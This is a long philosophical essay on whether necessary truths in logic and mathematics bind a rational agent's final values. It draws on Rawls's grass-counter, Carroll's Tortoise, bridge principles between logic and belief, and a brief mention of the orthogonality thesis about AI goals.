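# Whether necessary truths constrain what a rational agent concludes about its own values

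## What is being asked: necessity, rational agents and values

A necessary truth is one that could not have been false. For example, seven and five would make twelve even if human beings had never evolved. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such truths bear on what a person should care about. Mathematicians who have never met can work through the same proof and come to believe the same theorem. People who start with different values might likewise come to share the same ones if they all reasoned well enough. But it may also be possible to know all of logic and mathematics and still hold any values whatsoever.

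The question matters in moral philosophy because it bears on whether a person with terrible aims is reasoning badly or merely has aims that others have cause to fear. It also matters in decision theory, the formal study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and preferences, and comes up in writing about artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that, with some caveats, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it was. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If necessary truths led every good enough reasoner towards the same values, the thesis would be false at high levels of intelligence.

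### The grass-counter

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man is otherwise intelligent and makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls first suggests that the man may be neurotic, having developed an aversion to company early in life, and may count grass to avoid dealing with people. But if it really is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change his condition, Rawls concedes that counting grass is good for him and that a rational plan for his life will centre on it.

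Rawls tells this story for a fairly narrow purpose, which is to show that his definition of a person's good doesn't depend on what he calls the Aristotelian Principle. He defines a person's good in terms of the plan of life that it would be rational for that person to follow. The Aristotelian Principle says that people generally prefer activities that use more of their trained abilities, and it is false of the grass-counter. Rawls doesn't say that the man's life is admirable. He also doesn't say that the man may count grass at other people's expense, since he holds that rational plans always stay within the principles of right.

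The man is also a useful test of whether knowing necessary truths changes what someone values. Because of his profession, he knows more of them than almost anyone, and he still wants to count grass. But Rawls invented him, so the case can't establish that such a person could exist. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, mentions a similar doubt from the philosopher Sharon Street. She argues that once we fill in the details of such a character, we find either that his odd desire does give him reasons to act or that we can't really conceive of him. Bruckner agrees with her that intuitions about a character we have only partly imagined are weak evidence.

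### Kinds of necessity

Philosophers often explain necessity using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) defines a proposition as necessary if it is true in all possible worlds, and contingent if it is true in some but not all.

Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition of a logical necessity as whatever follows from the laws of logic. An example is "If the lawn is wet and square, then it is square", which a reader can see is true without knowing what a lawn is.

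"There is no largest prime number" is a mathematical necessity. The philosopher Kit Fine suggests defining a proposition as mathematically necessary if it is both metaphysically necessary and a truth of mathematics.

Metaphysical necessity is the broad kind in that definition. The standard example is that if gold exists, it has atomic number 79. A substance with some other atomic number might be yellow, heavy and expensive, but it wouldn't be gold. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made examples like this famous in the 1970s because the examples involve a distinction that philosophers had tended to overlook. The truth about gold is necessary, but it could only be discovered by experiment, so it is not *a priori*, meaning knowable by reasoning alone.

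This matters for the grass-counter because an agent that only reasons, however well, may never discover a necessary truth like the one about gold. Some mathematical truths may also be out of reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, as a possible example. Either the hypothesis or its negation is necessarily true, but for all anyone knows there is no way to find out which. Some philosophers reply that a perfect reasoner could settle the question, and others that the hypothesis has no definite truth value. If a necessary truth cannot be discovered, it will not change what any agent concludes about its values.

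"Must" also has a moral sense, which is easily confused with the others. It is morally necessary that nobody commits murder, yet some people do. By contrast, whatever is logically, mathematically or metaphysically necessary is also true. So the word "must" in "you must not murder" doesn't by itself put the rule in the same class as a theorem. "Murder is wrong" might still be a necessary truth, but that is a substantial claim that needs its own argument.

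### Two senses of "rational"

John Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) contrasts how philosophers and economists judge rationality. Philosophers sometimes consider a person's motives, and would call someone who longs to count all the blades of grass in the world irrational in some important respect, while economists generally ignore motives and would call that person as rational as anyone else. The post places Bostrom with the economists, because by intelligence he means skill at finding means to ends.

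Philosophers draw roughly this contrast when they distinguish structural from substantive rationality. Way (2022), reviewing Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, calls people structurally rational when their attitudes fit together, as when their beliefs are consistent and they intend what they take to be the necessary means to their ends. People are substantively rational when they respond correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* illustrates structural irrationality with someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but doesn't intend to get on the bike. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse race is substantively irrational, even though their attitudes may fit together perfectly well.

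An agent is rational in the thin sense if it is consistent and effective at reaching its ends, and rational in the thick sense if it responds to all the good reasons there are. The grass-counter, as Rawls describes him, is rational in the thin sense. Whether he is also rational in the thick sense depends on whether there are good reasons against spending a life counting blades of grass, and people disagree about that.

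Whether every rational agent who understood the necessary truths would give up a life of counting grass depends on what "rational" means. In the thin sense, a single coherent and well-informed grass-counter is a counterexample, so anyone defending the claim has to find a hidden inconsistency in him. In the thick sense, the defender needs only the premise that there is decisive reason, available to anyone who understands those truths, against living like this. The claim then follows from the premise and the definition of "rational", so the dispute is about whether the premise is true. Two people can therefore agree about everything in the man's mind and still disagree about whether a rational agent would give up counting grass.

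Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue that the two senses of rationality are deeply distinct. On their view, neither is a special case of the other, and coherence is not a matter of responding to reasons of any kind. Other philosophers think both rest on a single kind of rationality. If Fogal and Worsnip are right, showing that the grass-counter is coherent doesn't settle whether he is ignoring good reasons.

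### What "constrain" may mean

When someone claims that necessary truths constrain an agent's values, they may be claiming any of the following.

- Compulsion: every rational agent will in fact reach a given conclusion. For the grass-counter, this would mean that if he thinks clearly for long enough he will stop wanting to count. It is a prediction, and a rational agent who thinks it all through and carries on counting is a counterexample.
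- Requirement: an agent who fails to reach the conclusion is thereby irrational. People who carry on regardless are no counterexample to this, any more than speeding drivers are a counterexample to the speed limit.
- Limit: some aims can't be achieved, or some values can't be held together consistently, whatever the agent happens to believe.

Logic can require something of people without compelling them to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes someone who believes that Ann is either at the concert or at the museum, but who also disbelieves that she is at the concert and disbelieves that she is at the museum. A person can be in this state, but these attitudes are in tension, and the person has reason to revise something. Kant and the logician Gottlob Frege both treated logic as an account of how people ought to think, not of how they do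 think.

Limits work differently, because they don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Suppose the grass-counter wants to lay out two square lawns, one with exactly twice the area of the other, and wants all the sides to be a whole number of feet long. If the sides are *a* and *b*, he needs *a*² = 2*b*², so *a*/*b* must be the square root of two, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. He will fail whether or not he knows this, and however rational he is. There are limits on combinations of values too. If he likes the park better than the churchyard, the churchyard better than the cricket pitch and the cricket pitch better than the park, no ranking from best to worst can fit all three preferences. Whether it is irrational to have such preferences is a question about requirement, and the impossibility alone doesn't answer it.

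### Final and instrumental values

The grass-counter's mathematical work has only instrumental value for him, because he does it to pay for the food he needs to keep counting grass. The counting is a final value, meaning that he values it for its own sake.

Necessary truths can affect instrumental values. Say that a client offers a man a fortune to find the largest prime number. He knows Euclid's proof that there isn't one, so he turns the job down and looks for other work. The theorem has changed what he values as a means. That much is uncontroversial, and the dispute is about whether necessary truths also constrain final values, the things he values for their own sake.

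Rawls offers an alternative explanation, that the man counts grass in order to avoid people. If so, counting is only a means for him, and he might drop it on learning of a better way to be left alone. Rawls has to set that possibility aside before the case can test anything about final values.

### What would change his mind

The man who wants to count grass might not know what he is missing. Bruckner discusses two theories of well-being that rely on a similar idea. Richard Brandt counts only desires that would survive critical reflection on all the relevant information. Peter Railton asks what the person would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes of reasoning. Bruckner notes that it is tempting to suppose the desire to count grass would not survive. Bruckner's own test is much weaker. Satisfying the desire is good for the man as long as he could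 explain what he sees in it in terms other people find intelligible.

But even if Brandt's procedure did cure the grass-counter, it isn't clear that necessary truths would be what changed him. Most of the relevant information is contingent, such as what his talents are, what else he could be doing, and how much he would enjoy sailing. If he took up sailing and never counted again, we would have learned something about his psychology.

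For a necessary truth to constrain what the man who counts grass concludes about his values, he must be able to come to know it, and knowing it must either change what he wants or make it irrational for him to keep wanting it. The examples of gold and the continuum hypothesis show that a truth's being necessary doesn't guarantee that he can know it. More theorems about primes don't look promising, since none of them is about grass or what is worth doing. Other necessary truths seem more promising. One might reveal a conflict between the counting and something else he already values. Another might concern what any agent accepts simply by acting for reasons, in which case he has already accepted it. A third might be about value itself, for instance that a life of counting grass is a waste of his abilities.

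### Hume, Kant and the realists

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, we use reason to discover truths, including mathematical ones, and to find means to our ends, but the ends come from desire. Hume allowed that we may loosely call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, but he thought that someone could prefer the end of the whole world to a scratched finger without going against reason. The grass-counter might therefore learn a faster way to count from a theorem, but the theorem alone could never give him a reason to stop.

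Immanuel Kant disagreed about where ends come from. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he argued that reason sets some of them, and that these bind every rational being whatever it wants. The best known is humanity, which we must always treat, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. Kant also thought that people have a duty to develop their talents, which Rawls's man may be neglecting. On this view, the grass-counter could keep his hobby but couldn't rationally let it override everything else. Later Kantians have tried to derive such conclusions from the idea of an agent alone.

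The realist holds that there are truths about value to discover that don't depend on what anyone wants. Smith, in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, sets out two theories that take such truths as basic. T. M. Scanlon's starts from the relation of being a reason for something, which he thinks can't be explained in other terms. The other, inspired by G. E. Moore, starts from the property of being desirable in itself. Smith rejects Scanlon's starting point but accepts that there may be all the reasons Scanlon says there are. He uses Hume's example of someone who would let the world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger. On Scanlon's view, that person has decisive reason not to have that desire. Smith also says that standard versions of moral rationalism, the view that moral facts entail facts about reasons for action, treat the entailment as both necessary and *a priori*. A realist who accepts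 this can say that the grass-counter may be wrong about what matters, much as he may be wrong about a sum. Realists differ over whether he would stop counting if he saw the mistake.

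## Whether logic compels or requires anyone to believe its conclusions

A realist may compare the man who counts blades of grass to someone who has got a sum wrong. The comparison is attractive because rational people who are shown a proof seem to come to believe the theorem. But if a proof can't make anyone believe its conclusion, we shouldn't expect an argument about value to change what anyone values. Logic is a good place to test whether a proof can do this, because its truths are necessary and its simplest arguments leave little else to disagree about.

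### The Tortoise's refusal

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a short comic dialogue about someone who won't accept a conclusion. The Tortoise has Achilles write a small piece of Euclid's first proof in a notebook. In slightly simpler words, it goes as follows.

- A: Two things that each equal a third thing equal one another.
- B: Two sides of this triangle each equal a third thing.
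- Z: Those two sides equal one another.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. They also agree that a reader might not accept Z, either because they doubt A or B or because they accept both but doubt that Z follows. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second kind of reader and to force him, logically, to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, provided that Achilles writes it down with the other premises. Achilles then says that the Tortoise must accept Z, because if A, B and C are all true, Z must be true. The Tortoise replies that this is another conditional, which someone might doubt, but he is happy to grant it as D once Achilles has written it down too. The same happens with E. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached step one thousand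 and one, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Every premise after B has the same form: "if everything you have accepted so far is true, Z must be true". Adding such premises wouldn't help even if the Tortoise were less stubborn. If A and B are enough to establish Z, C adds nothing to the argument. If they aren't enough, C is false, and so the argument has a false premise. The Tortoise needs to infer Z from the beliefs he already has, and he can agree with any number of descriptions of that step without taking it.

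The Tortoise keeps the argument going only by changing his complaint, so the story doesn't show that no proof is ever finished. His original doubt is about equality. Once he has granted C, all he needs to reach Z is *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P together with "if P then Q". Somebody could be confused about equality but clear about "if", so a person who really had the original doubt would accept Z after granting C. Achilles also concedes too much by asking for C as an extra premise, which implies that A and B weren't sufficient. The proof was already complete with those two premises, even though it didn't persuade the Tortoise, and Achilles should have asked him what he found doubtful.

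*La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* ("Can logic move the mind?") defends the Tortoise's position and compares his regress with a similar one about action. On this view, no norm of reasoning or conduct can move anyone by itself. This is close to Hume's view of reason and desire, but it is still compatible with *modus ponens* being a norm that people ought to respect.

### Mrs Ganderhoot

Schueler (1995), in *Why "oughts" are not facts*, separates three questions that Achilles runs together.

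- Does Z follow from A and B?
- Is it reasonable for the Tortoise to accept Z?
- Will the Tortoise accept Z?

Z follows from A and B whether or not the Tortoise exists. Whether it is reasonable for him to accept Z depends on what else he knows. If he had measured the two sides earlier and found one longer than the other, the reasonable response would be to recheck A and B. Whether he will accept Z depends on his psychology. People sometimes reject conclusions they have overwhelming reason to believe because they are slow or inattentive, or because the conclusion would ruin a favourite theory or a friend's reputation. Achilles confuses these three questions when he warns that logic would take the Tortoise by the throat and force him to accept Z.

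Requirement concerns whether it is reasonable to accept Z, while compulsion concerns whether the Tortoise will accept it. It is a necessary truth that Z follows, but this doesn't settle either question.

Schueler then tells a version of the story that is about action. Old Mrs Ganderhoot has been standing on a street corner in the rain for some time. The narrator is about to cross on his way to the library, and she lists the facts that count in favour of helping her across. He accepts them all, and agrees that he morally ought to help her, that no other moral consideration outweighs this, and even that he ought to help her all things considered. Then he sees a gap in the traffic and sprints across without her.

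Philosophers call this weakness of will, and they have often treated it as a special puzzle about moral judgements, which are supposed both to describe something and to guide action. Schueler thinks the puzzle is much more general. It can be plainly true that someone ought to doubt that the car will make it into town, given how the engine sounds, and the person may still feel confident that it will. He argues that if "ought" judgements about belief don't trouble us, we have no special reason to be troubled by those about action.

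His argument also explains why Mrs Ganderhoot's later claims don't strengthen her case. Her long wait in the rain is a reason to help. "You ought to help" reports that there is a reason, or enough reason, but doesn't add another. If it did, we would have to add it to the list of reasons and ask what the longer list supports. The answer would be another "ought", which would also have to go on the list, and so on without end, as in Achilles' notebook.

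I think this argument defeats one quick case against moral truth, which is that moral claims can't be objective because people can accept them and remain unmoved. People can also accept a proof's premises and remain unmoved. The two cases may still differ in degree. It is easy to imagine agreeing that you ought to help and then running across the road instead, but much harder to imagine sincerely agreeing that the evidence conclusively shows it is raining while having no opinion about whether it is. So mathematics may have a firmer hold on belief than ethics has on action, though neither can force anyone to comply.

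### Arguments and possible minds

The Tortoise is a fictional character, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that for any argument, however convincing we find it, someone could build a mind that rejects it.

Part of his case is that a claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. This doesn't prove much by itself, since "No even number greater than two is prime" has infinitely many chances to be false and is still true.

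The rest of Yudkowsky's case describes how to build the dissenting mind. Suppose that a mind assents to an argument when a certain transistor outputs +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor and a little grey man underneath, who climbs out at the right moment and sets the output to −3 volts. This breaks no law of physics. Someone who insists that the argument would still persuade this mind has to suppose that something nobody built will appear from nowhere and stop the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

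He is addressing the hope that nobody needs to give an AI a moral principle because any sufficiently advanced AI would inevitably reach the right one. If he is right, whether an AI finds a moral argument convincing depends on how people built it.

The recipe works just as well for mathematics and science. A mind could fail to infer by *modus ponens*. Another could expect things to happen less often the more often they have happened before. If we pointed out that this way of predicting had always failed, it would take the failures as a sign of coming success. Another mind might never learn. For example, it might be certain that a monkey filled an urn by choosing each ball independently, with a one-in-four chance of red. After drawing three red balls in a row, it would still give the next one a one-in-four chance of being red, because on its assumptions the earlier draws carry no information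 about the later ones.

No argument about the age of the Earth would convince every possible mind, yet hardly anyone infers that the Earth has no definite age. So the lack of such a moral argument doesn't show that there are no moral truths.

People who wish for universally compelling arguments may reply that they hoped to convince any being that reasons well, not the little grey man. Perhaps all such beings would eventually agree about arithmetic and physics, and it would then be interesting to know whether they would also agree about what to value. This reply is circular if "reasons well" just means "accepts the arguments that we accept", because agreement is then guaranteed and uninformative. But we can describe good reasoning without mentioning any particular argument, for instance as a tendency to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. It is then a substantial fact that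 a mind without *modus ponens* would reason badly.

Judging reasoning by whether it helps a mind survive gives a similar result. If a mind doesn't want to die, knows that a drink is poisonous, and concludes that it should therefore drink it, that mind will soon die. Even so, a mind can benefit from ignoring a particular good argument, as when someone's income depends on not understanding it.

The grass-counter probably passes both tests, since he earns his living by reaching true conclusions and has enough to eat. Considering only good reasoners can restore something like compulsion for mathematics, and perhaps for much of science, without compelling him to change his values. To extend the compulsion to his values, the defender has to build something about values into the account of good reasoning, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

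### Whether the Tortoise is thinking

A more ambitious way to exclude the strangest minds is to deny that they are minds. Frege wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one should think "if one is to think at all". Many philosophers have taken this to mean that a being wholly insensitive to logic doesn't count as thinking at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the view using John Searle's distinction between two kinds of rule. Some rules, such as traffic laws, regulate something that people could do anyway, so a driver who ignores them is still driving. Others, such as the rules of chess, help make an activity what it is, so someone who keeps moving the bishop like a knight and dismisses an opponent's objections isn't playing chess. On this view, logic helps make thought what it is in the same way.

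People often make logical mistakes, so a sensible version of the view can't demand perfect logic. Leech's *Logic and the Laws of Thought* helps show what it can demand by distinguishing laws that are constitutive, normative, or both. A purely constitutive law separates things of one kind from everything else. If *modus ponens* were a purely constitutive law of reasoning, anyone who broke it would not be reasoning, so nobody could reason incorrectly. If it is both constitutive and normative, a thinker can break it but is always subject to it.

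In his reading of Frege, William Taschek suggests that to be answerable to logic, a thinker must be able to recognise logical mistakes in their own and other people's reasoning, at least when they are sincere and reflective, and perhaps with some prompting. The thinker needn't be able to state the rule, so a child who laughs at a contradiction meets this condition without ever having heard of *modus ponens*.

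The constitutive view is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that for every argument there is some mind that rejects it. To contradict the view, he would need a single mind that rejects every argument. A mind with one little grey man inside it might reason well about everything except the geometry of triangles, and Taschek's test would probably still count it as a thinker. The constitutive view can at most guarantee that all thinkers respond to some logic, which doesn't mean there is an argument they must all accept.

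A drawback of the view is its assumption that a full description of thinking must mention the standards that apply to it, as well as psychological or neurological facts. A critic who rejects that assumption may say that the view's conclusion depends entirely on what it means by "thinking". If a machine makes plans, builds things and wins wars, it won't matter much to its neighbours whether any of this counts as thinking. The same objection applies to the parallel claim that some philosophers make about agents and action.

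### Harman's gap

Even if logic doesn't compel anyone, it may still require things of us. People who contradict themselves, or who refuse to accept an obvious consequence of their beliefs, seem to be making a mistake.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that this impression rests on a confusion between two subjects. Logic is about relations among propositions, such as the relation between A, B and Z, and these relations never change. A theory of reasoning is about how people should form and revise their beliefs over time. *Modus ponens* makes no mention of belief, so it can't by itself be an instruction about what to believe. To get an instruction, we need a bridge principle, a general rule that links facts about what follows from what to norms about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with two simple candidates:

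- IMP, the implication principle: if your beliefs logically imply something, you ought to believe it.
- CON, the consistency principle: you ought to avoid having logically inconsistent beliefs.

IMP and CON are different principles, but in classical logic IMP leads to CON if we assume that nobody ought to both believe and disbelieve the same thing. Suppose that someone's beliefs are inconsistent, so that they can't all be true. Then all of them except the last imply that the last one is false. If the person believes everything their beliefs imply, they both believe and disbelieve the last one.

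Four objections, most of them from Harman, make trouble for these principles.

Suppose the grass-counter believes that every lawn in the park has fewer than a million blades and that the north lawn is in the park. He then counts two million blades on the north lawn. According to IMP, he ought to believe that it has fewer than a million, but he ought instead to give up the general belief. John Broome adds that every proposition implies itself. By IMP, then, anyone who believes something ought to believe it, however carelessly they formed the belief.

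One objection to IMP is that it demands too much. Under IMP, someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic ought to believe every theorem that follows from them, including theorems whose shortest proofs have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people are only obliged to do what they can do, they have no such obligation. CON faces the same problem, because an inconsistency may be too hard for anyone to find.

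"I am wearing blue socks" implies "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly" and infinitely many other claims of no interest. A person who tried to believe them all would waste limited mental capacity on clutter.

D. C. Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. A careful author writes a factual book and has excellent grounds for every claim in it. She also knows that long books by careful authors nearly always contain mistakes, so she says in the preface that hers must contain an error. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems to be exactly as confident as she should be.

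Suppose that the book contains 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and she should expect about three mistakes. If she believes whatever is 99% likely, she should believe each claim, but she should also be about 95% sure that at least one is false. IMP implies that she should believe the whole book is correct, which is very probably untrue. To satisfy CON, she would have to give up either a claim she has good reason to believe or the admission in her preface that the book contains mistakes.

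Unlike the other objections, the preface paradox doesn't depend on the author's limited time, memory or intelligence. Her doubts about individual claims add up as long as her evidence falls short of certainty.

### Repairing the bridge

A critic of IMP can still accept a different bridge principle. John MacFarlane distinguished eighteen by varying three things. The first is whether the norm says that you ought to do something, that you may do it, or that you have some reason to. The second is whether it concerns believing the conclusion or merely not disbelieving it. The third is which part of the sentence the "ought" applies to, and MacFarlane considers three placements.

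The placement of "ought" makes the most difference here. Compare two principles for a valid argument:

- Narrow scope: if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion.
- Wide scope: you ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion.

IMP has narrow scope, so someone who believes the premises can comply only by believing the conclusion. A wide-scope principle also lets them give up a premise. For example, the grass-counter who finds two million blades on the north lawn can satisfy the wide-scope principle by dropping his belief about lawns. This principle also avoids Broome's problem, because no one can violate "you ought not to believe something without believing it".

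Suppose someone tells the grass-counter that anyone with a rare talent ought to develop it, that he has a rare talent for mathematics, and that he therefore ought to develop it. The argument is valid, so the wide-scope principle forbids him to accept both premises while dismissing the conclusion. But he can reply that he used to believe the premise about talents and now sees that it is false. Logic rules out a combination of beliefs but doesn't settle which he should drop. To show that he has dropped the wrong one, his critic needs grounds for the premise about talents.

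Even a wide-scope "ought" doesn't resolve the preface paradox, since the author believes each of the 300 claims but doesn't believe that all of them are true. One response is to weaken "ought" to "has a reason", so that her reasons for modesty can outweigh her reason to believe the conjunction. MacFarlane objects that this is too lenient in simple cases. If someone firmly believes both premises of an obvious argument and disbelieves its conclusion, something has gone wrong, whatever their excuse. He is prepared to say that the author's obligations really do conflict and that she will fall short whatever she does.

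Hartry Field proposes a principle about degrees of confidence instead. If premises A₁ to Aₙ imply C, your confidence in them should satisfy:

confidence in C ≥ (confidence in A₁ + … + confidence in Aₙ) − (n − 1)

In other words, your doubt about the conclusion shouldn't exceed the sum of your doubts about the premises. This table applies the rule to an author who is 99% confident of each claim in her book. The middle column assumes, as before, that the claims are independent, but Field's minimum holds even if they aren't.

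| Number of claims | Chance that all are true | Field's minimum confidence in all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 98% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0% |

With two premises the rule is nearly as strict as MacFarlane wants, but with a hundred or more it doesn't constrain the author at all. The rule also explains why there is no exact number of premises at which she should stop accepting the conjunction. If the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true drops below one half at the sixty-ninth claim, but nothing else changes there.

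For an argument with no premises, n = 0 and Field's rule gives a minimum confidence of 1, which means certainty in every logical truth. There is no premise to give up, so the rule requires a particular conclusion outright. But these conclusions are statements like "if the lawn is wet and square, then it is square", which don't determine how the grass-counter should spend his time.

A sceptic can object that the requirement now comes from probability theory, not logic. Harman goes further and doubts that ordinary people have numerical degrees of confidence. He thinks that when we call one belief stronger than another, we may mean only that the first would be harder to give up.

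### Ideals, guidance and blame

In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2019) argues that philosophers in this debate have been talking past one another because norms serve different functions. Evaluations set a standard for what is correct, directives guide a person deciding what to do, and appraisals are the norms we use to praise or blame people.

He illustrates the difference with a utilitarian who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. A man lends his bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and she dies in an accident on the way to work. By the utilitarian's standard, lending the bicycle was wrong. But nobody would blame the man, and the standard could not have guided him because he couldn't foresee the accident.

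The same holds for the arithmetical theorem whose proof is too long to write out in the universe. A principle used for evaluation can imply that someone who believes the axioms but not the theorem falls short of an ideal. The principle would be hopeless as a directive, and Steinberger suggests that directives should depend on the person's own best estimate of what follows. Fair blame also depends on the person, since we may criticise a mathematician for missing something that a layman couldn't be expected to see.

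Sorting norms by purpose settles one of the conflicts in the debate. MacFarlane worried that if logic binds us only where we know what follows from what, ignorant people are free to believe what they like. That is a good objection to limiting an ideal standard in this way, but not to limiting advice, which has to start from what the person knows. The preface paradox is harder to resolve, because an author deciding what to believe wants advice that is strict about obvious arguments and lenient about long conjunctions, and sorting norms by purpose doesn't provide it.

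Suppose some enormously long proof showed that the grass-counter's preferences were inconsistent. He would fall short of an ideal standard of rationality even if no human could ever find the proof, but we couldn't blame him for that, and the proof couldn't guide him. People who claim that necessary truths require certain values of every rational agent should say whether they mean this ideal standard or one that can guide people and justify blame.

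All the principles above begin with a valid argument. Another possible repair is a bridge principle that begins with an invalid one and forbids us to reason as though the conclusion followed. It requires nobody to acquire new beliefs, so it can't clutter the mind. It also places no demand on the book's author, because the claim that her whole book is correct does follow from the separate claims in it. As advice, it would have to be limited to failures that people can recognise, since no mechanical method detects every invalid argument. If it succeeds, logic does give guidance, but only by forbidding some reasoning, never by requiring anyone to accept a conclusion. The principle could stop a moralist from claiming to have proved that counting grass is a waste of a life, and stop the grass-counter from claiming to have proved the opposite.

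### Whether the requirement comes from logic

So far the question has been how to state logic's demands. Some philosophers doubt that the demands are logic's own.

Niko Kolodny argues that it is wrong to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't because the evidence can't support both beliefs, not because they clash, as is usually said. At least one of them goes against the evidence, and would do so even if the person had never formed the other. If the evidence favours rain, the person could restore consistency by believing only that it isn't raining, but that belief would still go against the evidence. For Kolodny, consistency is a by-product of believing what the evidence supports, and wanting it for its own sake is a kind of fetish.

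Broome points out that Kolodny's argument works only if the evidence never leaves open which of two contradictory beliefs to hold. Even if Kolodny is right, logic may still matter indirectly, because evidence for a claim should usually count in favour of what it implies.

Kolodny's account makes it harder to extend the demands of logic to final values. If inconsistency in belief is bad only because it signals a failure to respond to evidence, then inconsistency in values is bad in the same way only if there is something for values to respond to. A realist can say that values respond to reasons. Someone who agrees with Hume about where ends come from must either find another explanation of what is wrong with inconsistent values or say that nothing is wrong with them.

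Gillian Russell argues in *Logic Isn't Normative* (2020) that logic is a descriptive theory with no normative force of its own. It bears on what we ought to believe only when combined with norms from elsewhere, such as the norm that we should believe what is true and avoid believing what is false. We might compare logic to a chart of the rocks in a harbour, which only describes the harbour but has implications for how a captain ought to steer, given that captains ought not to sink their ships.

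In a passage that Steinberger quotes, Frege allows that any law about what is the case, including the laws of geometry and physics, can be taken to prescribe that we think in accordance with it. Harman also noticed that anyone who believes that something is red ought to believe that it is coloured, although this isn't a matter of logic in the strict sense.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi counts Harman and Russell among the opponents of the view that logic is normative. She places Kant and Frege among those who think it is robustly normative, and Field among those who think it is only weakly so. In her view, defenders and opponents disagree about whether claims about validity are themselves normative claims. Russell can therefore agree that the Tortoise ought to accept Z and still count as an opponent, because she denies only that "Z follows from A and B" is itself a normative claim.

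I find Russell's position the simplest explanation of the difficulties with IMP. If logic only describes what follows from what, it isn't surprising that we need further norms about evidence, effort and relevance to determine what anyone should believe. If she is right, a necessary truth never requires anything by itself. The grass-counter presumably wants true beliefs about mathematics, since his clients pay for them, and given that aim, he can use logic to work out a good deal of what to believe. His fondness for counting grass isn't a belief, so the norm of believing what is true doesn't apply to it.

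### Rules that nobody could adopt

In lectures in the 1970s, Saul Kripke argued that someone who lacks certain basic logical rules cannot acquire them, at least in the way people usually imagine. Romina Padró developed the argument in her dissertation, *What the Tortoise Said to Kripke* (2015), and called it the adoption problem.

Suppose a man never infers a particular case from a general statement. He believes that all ravens are black, and he knows that there is a raven in a dark room, but it doesn't occur to him that this raven is black. We tell him that every general statement implies each of its instances, and he accepts this because he trusts us completely. Can he now work out the raven's colour?

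Someone who doesn't infer particular cases from general statements can't use a rule telling him to do so, because the rule is itself a general statement. To apply it to "all ravens are black", he would have to infer that a rule about every general statement holds for this one, which is the kind of step he doesn't make. If he could already make it, he wouldn't have needed the rule. *Modus ponens* has the same feature. If we told someone that whenever they accept P and "if P then Q", they should accept Q, they would have to use *modus ponens* to apply the advice.

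The Tortoise pretends to accept each conditional and then refuses to use it. Kripke's man is sincere and would like to cooperate, so his case shows that good will and true beliefs about logic may not be enough to make someone reason.

The argument covers only a few very basic rules, and only one way of acquiring them: accepting a statement of the rule and then acting on it. Someone might instead pick up the habit through training, or a surgeon or programmer might install it. Kripke was arguing against the idea, which he found in W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, that we could adopt a new logic much as scientists adopt a new hypothesis. The adoption problem also counts against the idea that logic compels belief, because a being that lacks the basic habits can't be argued into them. It doesn't settle whether caring about other people is a basic habit of this sort.

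### More than one logic

Logicians disagree about what follows from what, though the discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees. This disagreement affects a well-known proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The proof starts with the square root of two raised to the power of the square root of two. If this number is rational, it is the example we need. If it is irrational, raising it to the power of the square root of two gives 2, so there is an example either way.

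Classical logicians accept this proof. Intuitionists hold that we may not assert "the number is either rational or irrational" until we have a way to tell which, so for them the argument hasn't established anything. Mathematicians have since shown by other means that the number is irrational, but the disagreement about the original proof remains. Intuitionists also don't always infer "P is true" from "it is not the case that P is false".

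Logical monists think that when two logics disagree about what follows from what, at most one is correct. Pluralists think that several logics can be equally correct. According to J. C. Beall and Greg Restall, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true, and there are several legitimate ways to define "case". One yields classical logic and another yields intuitionistic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if both logics are equally correct, an intuitionist has only practical grounds for criticising a classical logician, since each has chosen to follow different rules. On this view, the claim that logic requires someone to believe something is incomplete until someone specifies which logic.

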